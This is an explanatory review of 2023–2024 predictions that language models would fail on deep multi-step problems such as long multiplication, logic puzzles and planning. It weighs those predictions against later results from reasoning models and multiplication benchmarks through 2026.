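# Predicted ceilings on language model reasoning depth and how they fared

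## What is reasoning depth, and what kinds of limit could cap it?

The reasoning depth of a problem is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Looking up a hundred telephone numbers takes a hundred steps but has a depth of one, because a hundred people could each look up one number at the same time. A treasure hunt with a hundred clues has a depth of a hundred, because each clue is needed to find the next.

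Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups argued that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would fail on problems beyond a modest depth. Some based this on tests of multiplication, logic puzzles and planning, and others on mathematical analysis. Nearly all the models they tested predate September 2024, when OpenAI released the first of a new type of model that writes out long working before it answers. Judging the predictions fairly requires knowing what kind of limit each one described, which requires knowing how these models produce text.

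### How a transformer produces text

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word, a few digits or a punctuation mark. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design. The network turns each input token into a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position, and sends these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every position draw information from the positions before it, and a feed-forward step then transforms each position's list separately. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one.

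Each run through the whole stack of layers is called a forward pass and produces one token. The software appends that token to the text, then runs the network on the longer text to produce the next one.

A model's designers fix its number of layers when they build it. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B, the largest model tested in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026), has 64 layers and runs all of them for every token, whether the question is the capital of France or the product of two 5-digit numbers. Each layer can perform many operations in parallel, but it cannot start until the previous layer has finished, so the number of layers limits how much sequential work a forward pass can do.

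*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives upper bounds on how many elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, Google's Gemma 3 models can carry out in sequence between one token and the next. The bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. These operations are much smaller than a reasoning step like "carry the 6", so the bounds don't show how many reasoning steps fit into a pass. A longer prompt barely raises them, since doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the bound for the largest model.

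A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps. Within a forward pass, results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only through the token that the pass produces. Once a model has written "63", the next pass takes 63 as input and can use every layer to work on it. A 64-layer model that writes 100 tokens of working can therefore send a calculation through 6,400 layers in sequence. Li and colleagues give the general rule that, without intermediate steps, the network's depth bounds the number of serial computations, while T intermediate steps raise the possible number to T.

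Researchers call such intermediate steps a chain of thought, or CoT. A scratchpad is a chain of thought in a fixed format that spells out the steps of an algorithm. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison traces the popular trick of telling a model to "think step by step" to a paper from May 2022. Researchers already knew that writing out steps could improve accuracy. Kurtulush cites a 2021 test in which a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) solved 20.6% of a collection of school arithmetic problems when it wrote out steps, and 5.2% after its developers trained it to give only the answer. OpenAI released GPT-4, which figures in many of the predictions, in March 2023, when models wrote out steps largely because they were prompted to.

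A reasoning model is a language model whose developers have used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to make it write long chains of thought before answering. OpenAI released the first one available to the public, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each problem, and that the model learned to notice and correct its own mistakes. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but if they are even roughly right, predictions based on GPT-4's behaviour in 2023 need to be tested again on reasoning models.

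### Counting the depth of 7 × 49

An exact definition of reasoning depth comes from Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, the study of multiplication and puzzles that started much of this debate. One takes an algorithm and a particular input, draws a node for each value that turns up during the run, and draws an arrow from each value to those computed directly from it. The result is the computation graph. A node's layer number is the length of the longest path that leads to it from any part of the input, and the reasoning depth is the largest layer number in the graph. (These layers have nothing to do with the layers of a transformer.)

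For long multiplication Dziri and colleagues allow five operations: multiplying two digits, adding, taking the last digit of a number, carrying the rest, and joining digits together. With those, 7 × 49 unfolds like this:

| Layer number | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 4 and 9 | the digits of the input |
| 1 | 63 | 7 × 9 |
| 1 | 28 | 7 × 4 |
| 2 | 3 | last digit of 63 |
| 2 | 6 | carry from 63 |
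| 3 | 34 | 28 + 6 |
| 4 | 4 | last digit of 34 |
| 4 | 3 | carry from 34 |
| 5 | 343 | 3, 4 and 3 joined |

The longest path goes from 9 to 63, to the carried 6, to 34, to its last digit 4, and to 343. This path has five arrows, so the reasoning depth is 5. Calculating 7 × 4 doesn't add to the depth, because it can be done at the same time as 7 × 9. Adding the carried 6 to 28 does, because the carry must be worked out first. Each further digit in the longer number brings another carry and adds two to the depth, so 7 × 349 has a depth of 7.

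The count depends on the algorithm, and a different algorithm for the same problem may be shallower. Someone who has memorized that 7 × 49 is 343 needs only one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that computer scientists have known since the 1980s of multiplication circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the length of the numbers, far more slowly than the chain of carries in long multiplication. They therefore measure a network's depth by the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. A depth counted from long multiplication is thus an upper bound on the serial work needed to solve the problem. A model can get the right answer without doing all those steps, and running out of depth is not the only possible reason for a wrong one.

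### Four kinds of limit

Four different limits could make a model's accuracy drop as problems get deeper, and each responds to a different change in conditions.

A forward-pass limit is a cap on what a model can work out without writing intermediate steps. The way to find it is to give the same model the same problems twice, once with room for working and once without. If accuracy collapses with depth only when the model must answer at once, the limit lies in the forward pass. If it collapses just as badly with the steps written out, the cause is elsewhere. ("At once" may mean a few passes, since an answer can run to several tokens. What the test withholds is the space for working.)

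Kurtulush ran this comparison on GSM8K, the set of school word problems mentioned above. Kurtulush had registered the hypotheses publicly beforehand, but already had part of the data. Without writing out its working, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 54% of the problems that take one calculation, 18% of those that take four to six, and 7% of those that take seven or more. With working, it stayed above 91% throughout. The last group held only 14 problems, so the 7% is one correct answer, but accuracy had already fallen to 18% in the group before it, which held 294. The gap between the two conditions was about as wide on a version of the problems with new names and numbers, so recall of memorised answers does not explain it.

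A token-budget limit comes from the number of tokens a model may write or keep in its context, the text it can take in at one time. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of disks between three pegs, the shortest solution for D disks has 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,023 moves for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. If a move takes ten tokens to write, a model with a budget of 64,000 tokens can list the solution for twelve disks but not for thirteen, however well it understands the puzzle. If the budget is the limit, raising it should shift the point of failure by a predictable amount. A model that fails with eight disks and most of its budget unused is limited by something else. A gain in accuracy from a larger budget, such as OpenAI reported for o1, is weak evidence of a token-budget limit unless the failed answers ran out of tokens, because extra tokens also let a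 model check its work.

An in-principle limit is a cap proved for an architecture, the general design of a network. No training can remove it while the proof's assumptions hold, so it should persist with more or better data and different training methods, but not when the design changes. Some designs would lift a limit on serial steps. Looped transformers, discussed in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), run the same layers repeatedly and so gain serial steps without writing anything. In recurrent networks, which pass an internal state from one token to the next, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that the longest hidden chain can grow in proportion to the length of the text. Written steps also take a model outside the assumptions of a proof about single passes, but how much they add depends on how many there are. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with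 Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that they add little if their number grows with the logarithm of the input's length, and more if it grows in proportion to the length.

An experiment can show that a theorem does not explain a given failure, though it cannot refute the theorem itself. One ordinary transformer that solves the problem at the size in question, under the conditions the proof assumes, is enough to show this. Size matters because many of these proofs concern inputs that grow without limit. For one theorem from 2024, Kurtulush calculated how long a prompt would have to be before the theorem guaranteed failure in the study's three models. Even the shortest length is a number with more than 10^34 digits.

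A reliability limit arises because each step has some chance of error and the model does not always repair its errors. If a model working on 7 × 49 carries a 5 instead of a 6, it will compute 28 + 5 = 33 and answer 333, even if it performs every later step correctly on the wrong input. The limit depends on per-step accuracy, the probability that a model performs one step correctly when the inputs to that step are correct. At 99% per step, with independent errors and no repairs, a model completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that real models depart from this simple calculation, because without written reasoning their per-step accuracy drops further as their own earlier mistakes build up in the context.

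A limit is one of reliability if catching errors raises it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) assigned each move of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle to a separate model call, sampled several answers, and accepted one once it led every other answer by a set number of votes. The system completed more than a million moves without a mistake. This voting works only if the correct answer is the most likely one at each step. If a model makes the same error every time, voting can't correct it, and the failure is not one of reliability. The experiment did not test error-catching alone, because it also kept every call short, and the researchers, rather than the model, divided the task into steps. But it does show that a small error rate per step need not limit how long a task the system can complete.

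### A model that fails at 5-digit multiplication

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) reports how well GPT-4 multiplied pairs of 5-digit numbers with five solved examples in the prompt. The model got none right when it had to answer at once and 44% right when it wrote out the partial products. A forward-pass limit therefore explains some of the errors but not all of them, because more than half the answers were still wrong even after writing out the steps had lifted that limit.

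The token budget played no part. Written in the format that Deng and colleagues used, the working for such a problem takes 74 tokens.

Transformers also have no in-principle limit that rules out multiplication at this size. Dziri and colleagues noted that all their tasks, including multiplication, belong to a class that transformers can express. GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter transformer that was old and tiny by 2024 standards, solved 1% of the 5-digit problems without written steps after ordinary training. Deng and colleagues then trained it on written steps and removed them a few at a time until it had to produce the answer directly, and it solved 95%. GPT-4's score of zero therefore reflects what it had learned to do in a forward pass rather than the most a stack of layers could be taught to do. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) attributes the failure to the standard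 training recipe, which does not lead a model to learn the links between distant digits that multiplication requires.

Unreliable steps could still explain the 56% of answers that GPT-4 got wrong with its working written out. A rough calculation gives this some support. If each of the 74 tokens of working had a 98.9% chance of being right, and no errors were corrected, 44% of the answers would be correct. The same rate would give about 19% for 7-digit numbers, whose working takes 148 tokens, and between 6% and 7% for 9-digit numbers, whose working takes 246. Deng and colleagues measured 3% and 0%, so if errors in individual steps were the cause, they became more frequent as the numbers got longer. Another explanation fits the figures equally well: GPT-4 had no dependable procedure for adding up many partial products, which would be a gap in what it had learned rather than a limit on depth.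 Voting on each step would have distinguished the two explanations, but the experiment did not include it.

The point of failure has moved with later models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that the strongest models stayed above 50% accuracy on multiplication up to 8 digits, while the accuracy of smaller models collapsed at 4 digits and all models failed at 15.

The predictions fall into four groups. For compositional tasks, which combine many simple operations in the right order, Dziri and colleagues expected transformers to keep failing on problems deeper or wider than their training examples, because the models match familiar patterns instead of applying a general procedure. According to the argument from accumulating errors, which Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made prominent in 2023, every extra token adds another chance of going wrong, so long answers almost surely fail.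 On planning, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and his colleagues argued that language models cannot by themselves work out a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Finally, mathematical proofs identify problems that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve without written steps, however it is trained. Some of these proofs rely on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

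## What did the 2023 study of multiplication, logic puzzles and dynamic programming find and predict?

Between January and May 2023, Dziri and colleagues, a team led from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tested language models on three types of problem that could be made harder in small, measured steps. They asked whether the models' failures were incidental or pointed to a lasting limit. They leaned towards a lasting limit and proposed two causes: models match fragments of problems they have seen instead of applying rules, and early mistakes carry into everything computed from them.

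### The three tasks

Each task has a known algorithm, so the researchers could draw the computation graph of any problem, measure its depth, and check a model's written steps against the correct ones. For multiplication, they used the long multiplication algorithm on numbers of up to five digits.

Einstein's puzzle concerns a row of houses. Each house has one value for each of several attributes, such as the owner's name, favourite sport and car, and the task is to fill in the whole table from clues. In one three-house example from the study, a clue puts Arnold in the third house. The tennis lover and the soccer lover live next to each other, so the basketball lover must live at one end. That person is Eric, so he lives in the first house and Peter lives in the second. Three more clues settle the cars and the remaining sports. To turn such a puzzle into a graph, the researchers used a solver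 that always fills in whichever cells need the fewest clues. Each node is a partly filled table, and each step fills at least one more cell. The example takes five steps.

The dynamic-programming task starts from a list of whole numbers between −5 and 5. The model must pick the numbers with the highest possible sum without picking two neighbours. Dynamic programming means solving small versions of a problem first and reusing their answers in larger ones. Here the algorithm works from right to left and records the best sum available from each position i onwards:

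dp(i) = max( dp(i+1), a(i) + dp(i+2), 0 )

In this formula a(i) is the number at position i. The solver either skips that number and keeps the best sum starting at the next position, or takes it and adds the best sum starting two positions later. The zero covers the case where taking nothing is best. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2 the best sums, from right to left, are 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8. A second pass from left to right then finds the numbers that add up to 8, which are 3 and 5. Each extra number in the list adds steps to the chain of calculations.

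Besides depth, the researchers measured average parallelism, which is the number of nodes in the graph divided by its depth. It indicates how many values a solver has to handle in parallel. The graph of 7 × 49 has 11 nodes and a depth of 5, so its average parallelism is 2.2. When both numbers in a multiplication get longer, depth, average parallelism and the length of the working all increase, so lower accuracy on larger problems does not by itself show that depth is the cause.

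### How accuracy fell with size

With no solved examples in the prompt, ChatGPT multiplied two 3-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. GPT-4 scored 4% on two 4-digit numbers, according to a summary that Dziri and colleagues published in November 2023. The team also found that GPT-4 solved every logic puzzle with two houses and two attributes, 10% of those with four of each, and none with five of each, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025). Solved examples that showed only a question and its answer helped little with multiplication and dynamic programming, and not at all with the puzzles.

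Examples with a scratchpad helped more. The multiplication scratchpad spelled out each operation in a sentence, for instance that 9 times 5 gives 45, so one writes down 5 and carries 4. With such examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 59% to 92% on 3-digit by 3-digit products but stayed near zero on the hardest problems.

Comparing GPT-4's answers with and without working suggests that most of its errors at three digits came from having no room for intermediate steps. Its errors on the largest problems must have another explanation, possibly the format of the steps. GPT-4 did far better on 5-digit products in the much terser format that Deng and colleagues later used. Dziri and colleagues had noted that other ways of writing out the steps might give different results. Their sampling settings may also have reduced accuracy. The software chose each token at random from the most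 likely candidates, up to 70% of the total probability, so when a model was unsure of a digit, it could write a wrong one even if it gave the right one the highest probability.

### Training GPT-3 on nearly everything

To check whether the models had too little practice, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, which means they trained the finished model further on examples of each task. For multiplication and dynamic programming, they generated every possible problem up to a maximum size and held back a fifth for validation and testing. There were too many possible logic puzzles to list, so they used a sample.

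| Task | Question-answer pairs | Largest problems in training | Tests beyond training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | about 1.8 million | 3 × 3 digits and 4 × 2 digits | 4 × 3 digits and larger |
| Dynamic programming | about 142,000 | lists of 5 numbers | lists of 6 to 10 numbers |
| Einstein's puzzle | about 41,000 | 4 houses, 4 attributes | larger puzzles |

GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones. Quanta Magazine reports 2% accuracy on 4-digit by 3-digit products, although the model had trained on 3 × 3 and 4 × 2. The researchers also split the problems by the depth and width of their graphs instead of by size, and GPT-3 again failed on problems with deeper or wider graphs than those in its training.

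Fine-tuning on scratchpads produced the same pattern. For multiplication, the researchers trained GPT-3 only on problems up to 3 digits by 2, and it scored between 92% and 100% within that range but failed beyond it. They used a smaller range because of the cost. A scratchpad example took about 250 tokens, compared with 20 for a question and answer alone. The team estimated that training on all products up to 5 digits by 5 would have cost $12 million without scratchpads and $700 million with them.

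Neural networks sometimes begin to generalise long after they have mastered their training examples, an effect known as grokking. Dziri and colleagues looked for it by training GPT-3 for 420,000 steps on question-answer pairs and 30,000 steps on scratchpads, but accuracy on larger problems did not improve. These runs made only about 60 and 40 passes through the data, respectively. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports training a small transformer for 50,000 passes on an invented task, with accuracy on some kinds of unseen example improving only late in the run. Those examples were new combinations of familiar steps, though, so the gains give no reason to think that longer training would have helped GPT-3 generalise to longer numbers.

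### A limit of the architecture or of the training?

An architecture that can't apply a rule repeatedly would fail beyond the trained sizes, but so would a capable one with the wrong training. GPT-3's examples never included a product of more than six digits, so they didn't favor a method that works at any length over one that works only up to six. Telling the two explanations apart requires keeping the transformer and changing something else.

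Quanta Magazine describes how Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland and his colleagues did this for addition. They gave the network extra information about each digit's position in its number. A transformer trained this way on 20-digit numbers added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, while one without the extra information reached about 3%. Adding two 100-digit numbers involves a long chain of possible carries, so the original failure was largely due to difficulty identifying each digit's position.

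The same change did not help multiplication nearly as much, according to Alexis Gallagher (2024) in *Faith and Fate: Transformers as fuzzy pattern matchers*. Gallagher finds the matching account useful but takes the addition result as evidence against its generality. If transformers could only match fragments, it would be odd for a small change in how they represent digits to fix addition but not multiplication.

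A control experiment in the appendix to *Faith and Fate* supports the same conclusion. The researchers suspected that GPT-3 might be failing because its tokens can combine several digits, so they trained GPT2-XL, an older model, from scratch on 90 million products of up to 4 digits by 4, with one token per digit. It still failed on 3 × 3 products. Since the model had trained on products of that size, its failure isn't evidence about generalising to larger ones. The smaller GPT-2 Small did learn 5-digit products once Deng and colleagues changed the training method. University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports a similar contrast, with under 1% accuracy after standard fine-tuning and 100% after Deng's kind of training. GPT2-XL's failure is therefore stronger evidence about its training than about transformers.

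The fine-tuning experiments therefore establish a narrower claim than the one about architecture, though none of this shows that a transformer can learn to multiply numbers of any length from short examples. Dziri and colleagues sometimes make the narrower claim, writing that systematic problem-solving does "not emerge from maximum likelihood training", the standard method of adjusting a model to make its training text as probable as possible. Elsewhere they attribute the failures to transformers, or to producing text one token at a time, but the experiments varied neither.

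### Evidence for "linearized subgraph matching"

The researchers proposed that the models do "linearized subgraph matching". A subgraph is a piece of a computation graph, such as the steps that lead from 7 and 9 to the carried 6. "Linearized" means that the graph is written out as a sequence of text. On this account, a model recognises pieces that resemble ones in its training data and joins them without having learned the rule behind them.

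**Relative information gain.** This measure predicts which shortcuts a task invites, before anyone tests a model on it. For one element Y of the answer and a set X of input elements,

RelativeIG(Y, X) = ( H(Y) − H(Y | X) ) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the entropy of Y, a measure of how uncertain its value is, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty left once X is known. A value of 0 means that X is no help, and 1 means that X settles the matter. When two 5-digit numbers are multiplied, their last digits together determine the last digit of the product, so the value is 1. Their first digits give 0.793 for the product's first digit, but only 0.088 for its second. Take 47 × 83, which is 3,901. The 7 and the 3 guarantee a final 1, and the 4 and the 8 alone put the product between 3,200 and 4,500, so it must begin with 3 or 4.

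A model relying on such shortcuts should get the first and last digits right and the middle ones wrong, and the models tended to do so. In the dynamic-programming task, the measure also correctly predicted that the models would find the choice about the first number easiest. However, a person who does long multiplication carelessly makes similar mistakes. If they multiply 47 by 83 and work out 47 × 3 as 131 instead of 141, they will get 3,891 instead of 3,901, with only the middle digits wrong. The partly correct answers are therefore good evidence that the models' errors were not random, but weaker evidence that the models had no procedure.

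For every value in a model's solutions to multiplication and dynamic programming problems, the researchers counted how often the whole subgraph leading up to it occurred in the training data. In both tasks, these subgraphs had appeared significantly more often in training when the model's final answer was correct than when it was wrong. The researchers concluded that pattern matching, not general reasoning, "may be the cause" of the correct answers.

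Part of this correlation may come from how Dziri and colleagues defined the measure. They took the subgraphs from the model's own solution, while the training examples contained only correct steps. If a model writes 7 × 9 = 62, that subgraph occurs nowhere in training, and neither do the subgraphs for later values that depend on the 62. A model that had learned the rule but sometimes slipped would therefore also show lower frequencies for its wrong answers. The published averages don't separate this effect from matching. Dziri and colleagues acknowledged a related weakness: without access to the models' internal activity, they could establish only a correlation between what a model wrote and the text before it.

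Chang and colleagues tested the idea with more controlled tasks. They argue that tasks like arithmetic let a model generalise in several ways at once, for example by using the fact that 3 × 8 equals 8 × 3, so they built tasks without such regularities. In one, a random table maps two symbols to a hidden value, and another random table combines that value with a third symbol to give the answer. Two pairs of symbols with the same hidden value are interchangeable, but a model can learn this only by seeing both pairs give the same answers when combined with the same third symbols. The more of these matches the training data contained, the more accurate the model was on new examples that depended on swapping one pair for the other.

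So matching is a real mechanism, and the amount of matching evidence can predict when it succeeds. This supports Dziri and colleagues' explanation of why models succeed at the sizes they were trained on, but it explains less about why they fail at larger ones. Chang's models stayed at chance, one in 50, on examples that needed a table entry absent from training, but no learner could have done better, because the table was random. Multiplying longer numbers needs no new entries, since the model has already seen every product of two digits.

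### One slip, many errors

The researchers also sorted each value in a model's working by where it went wrong. In the earlier example, the model carries 5 instead of 6 when multiplying 7 × 49.

- The carried 5 is a local error, because the step is wrong although its input was right.
- If the model goes on to write 28 + 5 = 33, the 33 is a propagation error: the addition is right but one of its inputs is not.
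- If it writes 28 + 5 = 34, the 34 is a restoration error, a correct value reached by a wrong computation.

A value counts as fully correct only if it and everything leading up to it are right.

GPT-4, when given solved examples, and fine-tuned GPT-3 got nearly all values fully correct in the first layers of the graph, but the share fell sharply towards zero in deeper layers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models could perform single steps but failed to "plan and compose" them.

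The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow from the counts. If the model makes no further mistakes after carrying the 5, the working contains one local error and four propagation errors: the 33, its two digits, and the final 333. Every step after the first mistake is correctly chosen and performed. A model that composes steps well but occasionally makes a mistake it doesn't repair would be expected to produce mostly propagation errors, so the data fit a reliability limit at least as well as an inability to plan. Multiplying the wrong digits or leaving out a partial product would be stronger evidence of bad planning, but the four categories don't single out such cases.

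Restoration errors are harder to explain if the model follows its own working. They were common in the puzzles and dynamic programming but rare in multiplication. However, the researchers found a similar pattern in 4-digit by 2-digit multiplication, a size absent from the training examples, where 82.3% of the correct final answers followed working with at least one error. A wrong intermediate value rarely leads to the right product by luck, so the answer must often have come from somewhere other than the written steps. The researchers suggested that GPT-3 had met many of these products during its original training on internet text.

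The model may have relied on memorisation, or it may have worked out part of the answer afresh from the question, which stays in its context throughout. Some of the errors may also have been harmless. The researchers counted any value missing from their own version of the graph as incorrect, so an unnecessary step could make sound working count as faulty. The figure covers only correct answers, and it shows that these scratchpads were an unreliable record of how the model reached them. It doesn't measure how deep the model's reasoning could go.

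### The predictions and their hedges

Dziri and colleagues' most testable prediction was that written steps would not solve the problem they identified. They wrote that transformers face "a fundamental challenge" because they produce text one token at a time, and that it "cannot be resolved by instructing the model to generate a step-by-step solution". In their view, the model picks each next word greedily, without a rigorous grasp of the whole task. From two mathematical propositions about accumulating errors, they concluded that transformers "will rapidly fail" as problems grow. They expected that overcoming or compensating for these limits would require "fundamental innovations".

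The researchers therefore advised using transformers for problems that need only a few chained steps or an approximate answer, such as the leading digit of a product. For anything harder, they recommended adding planning modules or refinement methods, which let a system improve its output over several rounds.

That last recommendation makes the prediction harder to score. A model that drafts, checks and revises within one long chain of thought might count as using a refinement method, in which case its success is compatible with the advice. But it still writes one token after another, which the researchers blamed for the problem. Their sentence about step-by-step solutions, read plainly, implies that such a model should fail on deep problems too.

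Dziri and colleagues hedged most of their general statements. They wrote that transformers "could be inherently limited" and "may have fundamental weaknesses" in tasks of this kind. They could not afford to train on more data or for longer, had only limited access to the largest models, such as GPT-4, and invited groups with more resources to extend the work. In the abstract in the full paper, they wrote that performance "will rapidly decay" as tasks become more complex, but the abstract in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has "can rapidly decay".

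Quanta Magazine described the findings less cautiously in January 2025, writing that the team had shown that models trained only to predict the next word are fundamentally limited in compositional reasoning. Dziri made a milder claim in the same article, saying that on hard tasks, models "might not be able to reason beyond what they have seen" in training. By then OpenAI's o1-preview had been available for four months, but the scores in the article came from the 2023 tests of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

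## How many digits can models multiply when they may write out the steps?

In June 2026, three commercial models multiplied two 9-digit numbers correctly on every try in a small informal test. In 2023, GPT-4 solved only 4% of problems multiplying two 4-digit numbers when given no worked examples. Multiplication directly tests Dziri and colleagues' claim that writing out the steps would not fix such failures. But the evidence is patchy, and some of it does not measure exact multiplication.

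### How the work grows with the number of digits

To multiply two n-digit numbers by long multiplication, a solver computes n² single-digit products, one for each pairing of a digit from one number with a digit from the other, and then adds them up. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, count at most n² − 1 additions for adding the products one after another. This count understates the work because each addition can involve several digits and carries.

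The last two columns below use the earlier calculation, which assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. If the error rate per operation is p, the chance of getting all N products and additions right is (1 − p)^N.

| Digits in each number | Single-digit products | Additions, at most | Correct answers at 99% accuracy per operation | Correct answers at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 73% | 97% |
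| 9 | 81 | 80 | 20% | 85% |
| 15 | 225 | 224 | 1% | 64% |
| 20 | 400 | 399 | 0.03% | 45% |

A model that makes one mistake in a hundred operations would get most four-digit multiplications right and most 15-digit ones wrong, even though its error rate per operation is the same.

As numbers get longer, the reasoning depth needed to multiply them grows more slowly than the number of operations. In long multiplication, the rows of partial products don't depend on one another, so the longest chain of dependent steps grows roughly in proportion to the number of digits. A model that writes out its working must still produce every row, so longer numbers test how long it can work without a mistake, and how many tokens it will generate, more than they test depth.

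### Test results from 2024 to 2026

GPT-4 and GPT-4o did poorly. In *Limits of Deep Learning*, Zubić, Soldá and colleagues (2024) measured GPT-4's accuracy at about 27% on 4-digit by 3-digit products, and they interpreted such results as a fundamental barrier for current architectures. Yuntian Deng, who led the study of 5-digit products described earlier, said in the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024) that GPT-4o struggled even with four digits, while OpenAI's then-new reasoning model o1 struggled mainly beyond nine.

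The later figures come from two tests. *LLM Mental Math* (2025) is an informal check of seven fixed products, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, with five tries at each. Balter and colleagues built a much larger set of 10,000 problems and presented them as text, images and, where possible, audio. The table also includes *Beyond Accuracy*, the algebra study from April 2026.

| Date | Source | Method and sample | Result |
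|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | University of Waterloo | Deng's own tests; no sample size in the interview | GPT-4o struggled at 4 digits, o1 beyond 9 |
| May 2025 | *LLM Mental Math* | 7 products, scores out of 7 | OpenAI's reasoning models solved 6; no model solved the 9-digit product |
| April 2026 | *Beyond Accuracy* | 50 problems per size, step-by-step prompt, answers within 0.5% accepted | Stronger models above 50% up to 8 digits; all seven failed at 15 |
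| 2026 | Balter and colleagues | 10,000 problems, reasoning settings not stated | GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 fell to 50% at around 4 digits; Gemini 3.1 Pro began to slip at around 10 |
| June 2026 | *LLM Mental Math* | The same 7 products, 5 tries each | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got 35 of 35 |

The jump between May 2025 and June 2026 is less certain than it looks. The first round's answer key for the product of two 9-digit numbers was wrong because the programming language JavaScript had rounded the true value, 121,932,631,112,635,269. JavaScript's ordinary numbers can't represent odd integers that large. A checker that compared digits exactly would have rejected a correct answer, so some of the older models may have solved the problem in 2025. The June update corrected the key, but nobody reran those models.

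The perfect scores also rest on few trials. A model that multiplies 9-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time would still get five out of five about once in 20 attempts. The numbers are unusually orderly, too. A product such as 987,654,321 × 123,456,789 may well appear in training text, in which case a model could recall the answer. Random numbers would have ruled this out.

Among the new models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34 of 35, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Mini each got 30. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got only 10.

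### Why GPT-5.4 fell at four digits and GPT-5.4 Mini did not

Balter and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by its load, which is the total number of digits multiplied by the number of non-zero digits. Two 4-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 8 × 8 = 64, and two 5-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 100. With typed numerals, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 50% at a load of 53, GPT-5.4's at 69 and Grok 4.20's at 70. The result for GPT-4o agrees with Deng's remark about four digits, but the result for GPT-5.4, a much later model, is surprisingly low.

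The logistic curve that the researchers fitted to GPT-5.4's answers gives over 99% accuracy at 3 × 3 digits, 68% at 4 × 4 and less than 1% at 5 × 5. If the error rate per operation had stayed the same, the score at three digits would imply about 98% at five. The curve smooths the raw scores, and the researchers chose its shape for convenience, but the drop is far too steep for a constant error rate to explain.

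The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did much better in *LLM Mental Math*. Fifteen of its 35 tries involved products of 6 × 6 digits or more, and it made only five mistakes in all, so it got at least ten of those 15 right. The smaller model is unlikely to be so much better at arithmetic. More plausibly, GPT-5.4 wrote little or no working in the larger test, which would make its collapse a forward-pass limit. This is an inference, because Balter and colleagues don't state how much reasoning they allowed each model.

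Their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro support it. Gemini made no errors at loads up to 100, by which point most other models' accuracy had fallen close to zero. It also wrote at least ten times as many tokens and took over an hour for each form of the test, compared with minutes for the others. When the researchers extended the range to 400, Gemini began to make errors at a load of around 360. One problem of that size is 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. Gemini may differ from the other models in more than the length of its working, so a controlled comparison would run one model on the same problems with several token limits.

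### The April 2026 algebra study

In *Beyond Accuracy*, all seven models scored zero on 15-digit products, which appears to be the firmest ceiling. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemma 3 12B, Meta's Llama 3 8B, Mistral's Ministral 8B, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3. None was an OpenAI reasoning model or from the GPT-5 generation. The prompt told the models to solve each problem step by step, but the study doesn't report a token limit, so some answers may have been cut off.

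A larger problem is that the researchers counted any answer within 0.5% of the true value as correct. For 12,345,678 × 87,654,321, an answer could be off by 5.4 trillion and still count. GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 100% up to eight digits on this measure, although the larger GPT-4o fell to 50% near four digits in Balter and colleagues' test. The eight-digit result therefore shows that the models approximate well, but it doesn't establish that they can multiply eight-digit numbers exactly.

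In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) asked small models to find products of up to 3 × 4 digits without writing out any steps. The wrong answers from one model, Qwen3.5-2B, differed from the true product by only 1.1% on average.

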